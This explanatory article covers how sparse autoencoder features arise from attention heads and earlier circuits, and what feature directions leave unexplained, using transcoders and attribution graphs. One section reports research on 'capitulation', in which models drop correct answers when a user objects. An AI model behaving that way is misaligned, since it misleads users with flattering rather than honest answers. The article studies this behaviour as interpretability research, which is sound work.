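# How attention and earlier circuits produce sparse autoencoder features, and what feature directions alone cannot explain

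## What are feature directions, attention heads and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which computations produce its outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, updates the vectors layer by layer, and then computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the research as having two stages. Researchers first look for features, the interpretable units that the model computes with, and then for circuits, the processes by which those features interact to produce an output. Sparse autoencoders are a leading tool for the first stage. The second stage requires explaining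 how earlier layers, including their attention heads, produced a feature.

### The residual stream

Each token position in a transformer has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token, and every layer then adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues define the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. At position t:

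x_t = embedding of token t + all attention outputs so far at t + all MLP outputs so far at t

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so its output stays available to every later layer unless one of them adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and heads cancel earlier outputs in this way.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It multiplies the vector at t by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies the output by a second matrix and adds the result to the vector at t. Only attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at one word can carry information about an earlier word only if an attention head has moved it there.

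Every layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole vector space, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. We therefore have no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything in particular, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

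### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A representation can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into a shorter vector and then recover them. They gave one network five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of others.

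A small calculation shows why superposition depends on sparsity. Suppose we space five feature directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. If we subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero with a ReLU, only the active feature remains, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only the inactive feature remains. Superposition is therefore useful when such overlaps are rare. It works far better in spaces with thousands of dimensions than in a plane, because they have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, though Elhage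 and Hume's group left open how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition after the fact. It is a separate, small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in a language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

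Here σ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, and b_enc is a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions:

x = Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec + error

The vector d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, and current work such as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses it to define the feature's direction. The error is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Training minimises the size of that error plus a penalty that keeps the activations sparse. The objective has no term for how the language model computed x or how it later uses x.

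*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Many of the features responded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2024) applied it to the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, with up to 34 million features.

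*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that an SAE does not reveal a unique basis of features, and that its decoder vectors are candidates. Some of the freedom in choosing these vectors is harmless. Doubling a decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, which is why implementations often fix the vectors' length. But Bricken and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. They ended up with hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. They suspected that the sparsity penalty might be partly responsible, but also that the model really does represent some of these combinations of word and context separately. They stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally made of features.

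### What switches a feature on, and what it writes

An SAE feature uses separate vectors to detect a concept and to represent it. The encoder vector (a row of W_enc as written above) determines which inputs switch the feature on. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is on.

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ because the encoder has to distinguish the feature from similar ones. Suppose features 1 and 2 have decoder vectors d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder used d_2 to detect feature 2, an input containing only feature 1 would score 0.8, even though feature 2 is absent. An encoder vector of (0, 1.67) avoids this because its dot product is 0 with d_1 and 1 with d_2, but its cosine similarity with d_2 is only 0.6. Bricken and colleagues found this pattern in three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The three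 features had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors were further apart.

In a replication published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, the outside researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature in another one-layer model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average across layers of about 0.8 for SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and values well below Gemma's for SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. By these measurements, the two vectors are not interchangeable, and how much they differ depends on the model and the SAE.

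Researchers usually use the decoder vector when they need a single direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains that the encoder is discriminative, so its weights may reflect whatever helps to tell features apart as well as the signal itself, while the decoder is generative. The decoder vector is the right choice for some purposes, but it limits what an experiment can establish. Setting z_i to zero subtracts z_i d_i from the activation, and as Liu and Deng point out, this tests only the effect of what the feature writes. It cannot confirm a claim about which inputs turn the feature on.

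### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. For one head and one destination position t, the computation runs as follows:

1. Multiply the destination's vector by the query matrix: q_t = W_Q x_t.
2. Multiply the vector at every source position s, from the start of the text up to t itself, by the key matrix: k_s = W_K x_s.
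3. Take the dot product of the query with each key and divide by the square root of the head's dimension. This gives the attention score of each source.
4. Apply a softmax: exponentiate the scores and divide by their total. The resulting weights A_ts are the attention pattern, and they sum to one.
5. Multiply each source vector by the value matrix, v_s = W_V x_s, and average these values using the weights.
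6. Multiply the average by the output matrix W_O and add the result to the stream at t.

If three source positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the destination receives mostly information from the first position.

The four matrices only ever matter in pairs. Substituting the earlier steps into the later ones gives:

score(t, s) = x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_s / √d_head

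output(t) = Σ_s A_ts (W_O W_V) x_s

The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues built their 2021 framework around this separation and found its effects in the behaviour of one-layer models. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit handles the pairing of "keep" with "in" or "at", while the OV circuit handles the pairing of "keep" with "mind" or "bay". Because neither circuit handles all three words together, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They frequently observed errors of this kind.

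Separating the circuits also simplifies the analysis, because with the weights held at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the head's output is a fixed linear function of the source vectors. Everything that earlier layers added at a source position passes through the same matrix, and the contributions are summed. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described this as running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before each layer). Ameisen and colleagues extend the idea to full language models by also freezing the normalisation factors and replacing the MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

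Attention is no longer linear when the attention pattern depends on the input. Suppose an earlier layer adds something at the second position that raises its score from 1 to 3. The weights become roughly 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The first position loses more than half its influence on the destination, although nothing about that position has changed. The nonlinearity arises because a score multiplies one part of the stream by another, and because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

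### Circuits and composition

A circuit is a set of causally connected features or components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, that together produce some behaviour. Two features are causally connected only if changing one changes the other, so features that tend to be active on the same texts may not be connected.

Attention heads connect through the residual stream when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. The 2021 framework calls this composition and divides it into three forms by which of the later head's inputs is affected. In V-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the later head's values, and the two act like a single head that moves information twice, with a combined attention pattern and OV matrix. Q-composition and K-composition feed the later head's queries and keys respectively, so they change where it attends, which no single combined head can reproduce.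 An MLP layer's output can also enter a later head's queries, keys and values through the stream.

The standard example is induction. A text contains some token [A] followed by [B], and later [A] turns up again. A model that exploits repetition should now predict [B]. No head can do this on its own by matching [A] with [A], because that would lead it to the earlier [A] when the useful information sits one position further on. Two heads in successive layers can manage it:

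1. At the position of [B], a previous-token head attends one step back and writes into the stream a record that the preceding token was [A].
2. At the second [A], an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The key at [B] now contains the record of [A], so query and key match and the score is high.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of [B] to the current position and raises the logit of [B].

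The second step is K-composition, in which the later head uses keys that the earlier head has, in effect, shifted forward by one position. Elhage and colleagues reported this arrangement in a two-layer, attention-only model, where one first-layer head composed with several second-layer heads (they later corrected their chart of composition strengths, which a software bug had distorted). To test the explanation, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence. The model's weights also supported the explanation. On a summary statistic based on eigenvalues, the induction heads stood out both for matching identical tokens in their QK circuits and for copying tokens in their OV circuits, though the team did not regard that statistic as proof.

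This is good evidence about a very small model. Elhage and colleagues also reported that large models form many induction heads from the same building block, but they acknowledged that attention-only circuits cover a minority of what such models do, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It is also unclear whether single heads are the right units in large models, where one behaviour may be spread over several heads (the hypothesis of attention superposition).

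In the two-head mechanism, freezing attention hides how the induction head's attention pattern depends on the previous-token head. Removing the previous-token head from the running model leaves the induction head with no record of [A] to match, so the model no longer predicts [B]. But if the induction head's pattern is held at its recorded values, the head still attends to [B] and copies it after the same removal.

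## What does a feature direction leave unexplained?

Researchers could explain why an induction head attends where it does because they traced its keys back to an earlier head. Studies of SAE features usually start with only a direction at one layer, which leaves three separate questions: on which inputs the feature is active, what it changes downstream, and what computation made it active.

Answers to these questions are easy to confuse. Researchers can show that a feature affects a model's behaviour by adding its direction to the residual stream and observing the change. This causal experiment can be mistaken for an explanation of the feature, but it doesn't show what causes the feature.

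### Which experiments answer which question

Activating examples and probes show when a feature is active. To find activating examples, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations to predict some property of the text. If the probe predicts that property accurately on new text, the activations at that layer contain information about it.

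A feature direction may predict a behavior even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a direction that predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.632 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), better than their shuffled-label baseline. Removing the direction had no detectable effect on how often the model capitulated.

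Steering and ablation address a feature's effects. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction d to the stream while the model runs, and ablation subtracts whatever the feature was contributing. Write f for everything the model computes up to the SAE's layer, and g for everything after it:

normal run: g(f(input))

steering: g(f(input) + αd)

ablating the feature: g(f(input) − z d)

Two models can have the same later layers g but different earlier layers, f_1 and f_2, that produce the same activations on the inputs we test. Steering or ablating the feature on those inputs will then give the same result in both models, at any strength α. A successful steering experiment is therefore no evidence for one account of the earlier layers over the other, and repeating it on more inputs where the activations match does not help.

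Steering can mislead even about a direction's effects, because a direction can control a behaviour without recreating the state from which the model normally produces it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested function vectors, which are steering directions built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts with correct demonstrations and on prompts with shuffled ones. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had almost no effect.

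Some studies trace a steering vector's effects through the later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that a refusal vector acts mostly through the OV circuits of later heads, and that freezing their attention patterns makes little difference. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and finds that last-layer vectors mainly promote particular opening words, such as "To" and "Step". These studies explain mechanisms in g, but not what causes the direction, because the researchers added it themselves.

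To find a feature's causes, researchers have to change something earlier in the model and measure the feature.

### The "Captain Reyes" example

Suppose a model has a feature that researchers have labelled "name of an officer". In all the text they have used, "Reyes" always follows "Captain", and "Captain" never comes before any other word. The feature is active at strength 1 on "Reyes" and is inactive everywhere else. Here are two circuits that could produce it:

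- Circuit A uses attention. The embedding of "Captain" contains a tag for military rank. A head attends from each token to the one before it, and its OV circuit turns the tag into d at the new position.
- Circuit B uses no attention. An MLP neuron responds to the embedding of "Reyes" and writes d.

Both circuits leave the same vectors in the stream at the SAE's layer, so an SAE trained there learns the same feature, with the same encoder and decoder vectors. In both cases, the top activating examples are all "Captain Reyes", and a probe for officers performs equally well. Each intervention on the stream, whether adding 4d or subtracting d, has the same effect on the output under both circuits.

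We can tell the circuits apart with text that breaks the pairing. The table shows the feature's activation on the second word, and the last column is for a model that runs both circuits at half strength.

| Text | Circuit A | Circuit B | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Reyes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse Reyes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Captain Lindqvist | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nurse Lindqvist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

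The label "name of an officer" is wrong for both circuits. Circuit A detects any word that follows "Captain", including "said" in "the captain said" if "captain" has the same tag as "Captain". Circuit B detects the token "Reyes". Both descriptions fit the original text equally well.

Better test text solves this problem, but not every problem of this kind. Suppose two heads, H1 and H2, both copy the rank tag from the previous token. H1 writes it along a direction u_1, and H2 writes it at the same strength along a perpendicular direction u_2. A later MLP neuron reads the tag and writes d. In circuit C the neuron reads only along u_1, and in circuit D it reads only along u_2. Because the two heads always write the same amount, the neuron receives the same input in both circuits on any text. The residual stream at every layer and the output of every head are also the same in both circuits.

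No recording of activations can distinguish circuit C from circuit D, but removing H1 while the model runs can. The feature then falls from 1 to 0 in C and stays at 1 in D. If the neuron instead averaged the two readings, the feature would fall to 0.5. In a toy model we could also look at the neuron's input weights, but in a large model we would first have to interpret the directions they read. Training another SAE between the heads and the neuron would not help much. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when two true features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The tags along u_1 and u_2 always occur together, so an SAE could easily merge them into one feature.

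Shih and colleagues found a similar but less clean result in trained models. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the running state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves, and they tested two versions of the task that update this bit differently. When they edited the model's internal representation of the bit at one token, the model usually applied the next move to the edited value. The next state matched the edit in 80% of cases in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. Editing only one or two dimensions was enough to produce the effect.

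However, the routes from the edited bit to the next state differed considerably between the two versions. In one, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 68.7%. Shih and colleagues could not have predicted this difference from the edited directions, and had to intervene on the components that carried the information to find it.

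### SAEs decompose representations

If two models produce the same activation vectors at a layer, SAEs trained there with the same settings and random seed will be identical, even if the models compute those vectors differently. The SAE's equation for an activation vector x is a claim about what x consists of. To decompose the computation that produces x, we would need a second equation that gives each feature activation z_i in terms of earlier features.

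Ameisen and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a footnote on terminology. They prefer the word "feature" because it captures a unit's computational role, and they think it is more appropriate for transcoder neurons than for SAE decoder vectors. A transcoder at least approximates a step the model takes, from an MLP layer's input to its output.

SAE features can still be useful in causal experiments. Researchers can remove an earlier attention head and measure how a feature's activation changes. The causal information then comes from removing the head, and the SAE supplies only the variable to measure.

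### What the weights show about a feature's uses

Liu and Deng try to establish what a feature does from the weights of the model and the SAE, without running any text. For each feature they compute four projections:

- The encoder vector times the token embeddings gives every input token a score, which estimates how strongly that token would switch the feature on.
- The decoder vector times the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final stream into logits, shows which output tokens the feature promotes.
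- The decoder vector times the query matrix of each head in the next layer shows how the feature changes the query at its position.
- The decoder vector times the key matrix of each of those heads shows how the feature changes the key at its position, and so how strongly it attracts attention from later tokens.

If q_i is the query projection of feature i and k_j is the key projection of feature j, the raw score between them in one head is

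s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

The two token projections identify features with a readable meaning. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores concentrate on few tokens. About a quarter of features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are semantic by the decoder projection. That share depends heavily on the cutoffs, falling from 50.5% to 10.0% for the 9B model as they tighten. The pattern across layers depends less on the cutoffs. In Gemma, semantic features are most common in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder projection identifies almost no features as semantic in the first layers and more than 50% in the last one, while the encoder projection identifies many at the start and hardly any after the first third of the model.

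Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation. They took up to 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and in Llama-3.1-8B, set each to zero on the prompt where it is most active, and measured the logit of its top predicted token. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. The median change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

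To study attention, they applied a softmax to the raw scores as if every feature in the dictionary were competing at once. A query specialist is a feature that gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention from each of its ten strongest queries in at least one head. The shares below are averages over all layers.

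| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These figures don't measure the share of features that direct attention in ordinary use. Perhaps a few hundred features compete on a real prompt, while the simulation has 16,384 competing for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama. Liu and Deng suggest that the larger dictionary is one reason for Llama's low figures, because each feature competes with more others and one role may be split among several features.

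The ablations support the classification. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.010 to 0.246, compared with at most 0.0017 for the matched controls. Within each specialist-control pair, the specialist's effect was typically 43 to 2,161 times as large, depending on the model and layer. Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001, partly because the average covers dozens of tokens, but this was still 9 to 37 times the control's effect.

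These ratios may make the method look better than it is. The controls match the flagged features in decoder vector length, but an ablation removes that length multiplied by the feature's activation. Each flagged feature was tested on the prompt where it activated most strongly, while its control only had to be active there. Some of the gap could therefore come from stronger activation. That seems unlikely to account for ratios in the hundreds, but matching on activation as well would have shown whether it does.

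In both Gemma models, features without coherent output tokens tended to have stronger query and key scores than semantic features. A feature that looks meaningless from its top tokens may therefore help route attention, and we could easily miss this role if we label features by searching for meaningful activating examples.

Liu and Deng describe their approach as supplying "the causal half missing from activation-based interpretability". This is fair for a feature's effects, though their attention analysis covers only the next layer and would miss features that later heads read. The approach reveals very little about a feature's causes. Its four projections use the SAE's own vectors, the embedding and unembedding, and the next layer's attention weights, but not the weights of the layers that computed the feature. Circuits A and B differ only in those earlier weights, so all four projections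 would be the same for both.

The encoder projection comes closest to addressing causes, but it assumes that a token's embedding reaches the SAE directly. In circuit B, an MLP neuron reads the embedding of "Reyes" and writes d, which may point in a direction unrelated to that embedding. The encoder responds to d, so "Reyes" could have a projection of zero even though it is the feature's only cause.

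The projections are more useful for explaining causes when we start from a later feature and work backwards. If a feature in layer 10 changes where a head in layer 11 attends, it helps determine what information that head moves. QK attribution uses this by splitting the attention scores on a given prompt among pairs of features.

### When a direction is enough

Many uses of a feature don't require knowing what causes it, such as which attention head wrote its direction. A monitor has to give reliable readings on the text the model will encounter, and a steering vector has to change the model's behavior dependably without too many side effects.

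Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on those stories, subtracted the mean across emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. To check that the vectors tracked meaning, they changed only a number in a sentence, such as how much Tylenol a user had taken, and activation along the vectors changed too.

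They also had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with its reading on the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with its reading on the "hostile" vector. On average, steering with "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. These interventions were large, with vectors half as long as a typical activation, so the warning from Shih and colleagues about unnatural sizes may apply. But across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the correlations measured without steering (r = 0.85), which is hard to explain if the vectors were unrelated to the model's normal processing.

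These experiments give good evidence about when the emotion vectors are active and what they affect, but they do not identify which attention heads and MLP layers use a number in a sentence about painkillers to activate an emotion vector.

Aamir and Bin Adil found a capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.778. Removing it cut the rate at which the model reversed correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0%, so roughly three quarters of the behaviour remained. They conclude that the direction is causally implicated in capitulation in that model, "not that we have located the mechanism". In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a weaker direction, with an AUROC of 0.710, had no detectable effect.

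A feature direction is a less safe basis for a monitor when the inputs change in untested ways. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the "name of an officer" feature is active. If the model uses circuit B, the monitor will miss every officer not called Reyes and raise a false alarm for every nurse called Reyes. Testing on more varied text would expose the fault, and collecting that text often takes less work than tracing a circuit. But the testers have to think of the right text, and they will know what to try if they know the circuit.

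Knowing the circuit may also improve control. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads, and reports that adjusting them controlled the emotion in generated text more accurately than steering or prompting. The evidence covers only six basic emotions in English.

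## How is a feature's activation traced to earlier features?

Tracing a feature back requires an equation for its activation in terms of earlier features, which an SAE does not provide. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so its dot product with the feature's encoder vector splits into one term for each output. MLP layers are harder to trace through because they are nonlinear.

### Why MLP layers block simple attribution

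Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two features in the layer's input, and a later SAE feature depends on the neuron's output. If q is 0, raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron. If q is 1, the same change raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. No single number describes p's effect on the later feature, because that effect depends on q.

The chain rule expresses the same problem in general form. If z is the activation of an earlier feature, z' that of a later one and y the output of the MLP between them, a standard gradient-based attribution is

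z × (∂z'/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

The last factor changes with the input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) add that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Their example is a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from that result whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

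Earlier in 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues had worked around the problem with approximations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small open model, and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the size of the change. In our example, if p = 1 and q = 0.2, the neuron's output is 0.2 and its gradient with respect to p is 1. The estimated drop from setting p to 0 is therefore 1, but the real drop is 0.2.

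Marks and colleagues found this estimate accurate for most features but poor in the earliest layers. They switched to integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. In the example, the gradient is 1 only while p is above 0.8, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is right. The method still only estimates the effect of one change on one input.

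### Transcoders move the nonlinearity into the feature

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer instead. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but x is now the MLP's input and the training target is the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The transcoder also has a ReLU, but it is inside the feature. Once other transcoders have replaced any MLP layers in between, only linear operations connect the output of one transcoder feature to the input of a later one at the same position. In the example, a transcoder feature could itself compute ReLU(p + q − 1). The contribution of p to that feature's input is then p, whatever the value of q.

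If d_s is the decoder vector of an earlier feature s, and e_t is the encoder vector of a later feature t at the same position, the direct contribution of s to t is

z_s × (d_s · e_t)

The first factor depends on the prompt and the second only on the weights. This separation did not make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

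A large weight between two features doesn't prove that the model uses the connection. With millions of features sharing one stream, some pairs will have large dot products by chance. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. They call this interference, and it is one reason they mostly study connections on particular prompts.

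### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of strengthening appears as another feature, which makes the path long. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten such chains because its features write to more than one layer. A feature reads the stream at its own layer ℓ' and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at ℓ' and at every layer after it. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all features up to that layer:

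ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a_ℓ'

Here a_ℓ' is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ'. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT collapsed the whole chain into features in layer 1. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The shorter CLT graph may leave out real steps. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other in turn, which the CLT graph cannot show. If the original model works this way, the CLT reaches the same result by different steps.

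The CLT is also only an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 10 million features for the 18-layer model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They tested the 10-million-feature CLT on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the CLT replaced every MLP layer, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Errors in one layer feed into the next, so the researchers needed a way to correct these errors before studying any single prompt.

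### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. At every layer and position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. Each difference becomes an error node.
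3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at the values they had in the original run.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error node on each later feature and on the output logits. These effects are the graph's edges.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

After the second and third steps, the rebuilt model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This isn't evidence that the transcoder works well, because the match would be exact even if the transcoder had learned nothing and the error nodes supplied the entire MLP output.

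Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. Replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from errors.

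Freezing is what makes the edges linear. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

edge(s → t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ})

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads the stream. A per-layer transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has one term.

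The matrix J_ℓ describes what happens to a vector on its way from the source to the target. It is a sum over paths, and each path is a product of steps, one for each attention layer it crosses:

J_ℓ = Σ_paths (last step × … × first step)

A step can leave the vector at its current position, in which case it is the identity matrix. Or it can go through an attention head h from position j to position i, in which case it is

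A_h(i, j) × W_O^h W_V^h

This is the head's attention weight multiplied by its OV matrix. (The frozen normalisation factors also rescale the vector, which the formula leaves out.)

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, uses a single backward pass from a target to compute the exact total effect of every earlier node, without listing the paths between them. During that pass, it treats the attention patterns, normalisation factors and earlier MLP outputs as constants. It repeats the process for each target.

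A feature's incoming edges, plus any bias, sum to its input before the nonlinearity. The effect of removing a source on the feature's activation can therefore differ from the source's edge. Suppose a CLT feature is active only if its input exceeds 1, and it receives edges of 0.6 and 0.7. Its activation is 1.3. Without the first source, the input is 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 1.3 rather than 0.6.

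We can use these graphs to answer some of the questions that a feature's direction alone cannot answer. For example, tracing the officer feature back would distinguish the two "Captain Reyes" circuits without any new text. The feature's input would come from the embedding of "Captain" through an attention head in circuit A, and from an MLP feature active on "Reyes" in circuit B.

### Pruning the graph

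Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If F receives equal input from two tokens, each token has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 on the logit through F.

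If M is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The graph for one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, had 236 nodes at a 95% threshold and 55 at the default. The researchers then group related features by hand, because a model may have several features for "Digital" that play the same role.

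Pruning can remove nodes that matter, because the graph has no edges for a node's effect on where a head attends. A node that matters only through that effect is calculated to have little or no influence. Ameisen and colleagues may have seen an example in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affected attention patterns.

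### One edge, with the attention weight taken as given

Consider an edge with only one path, through a single attention head. The source feature has an activation of 2, and the head gives the source's position a weight of 0.5. The OV matrix turns the source's decoder vector into a new vector, whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.6. We can call this number the OV alignment. The contribution is

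2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

If the attention weight had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the contribution would have been 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12 instead of 0.6. The source's contribution therefore depends heavily on the attention weight, but the graph takes that weight from the original run and includes nothing that explains it.

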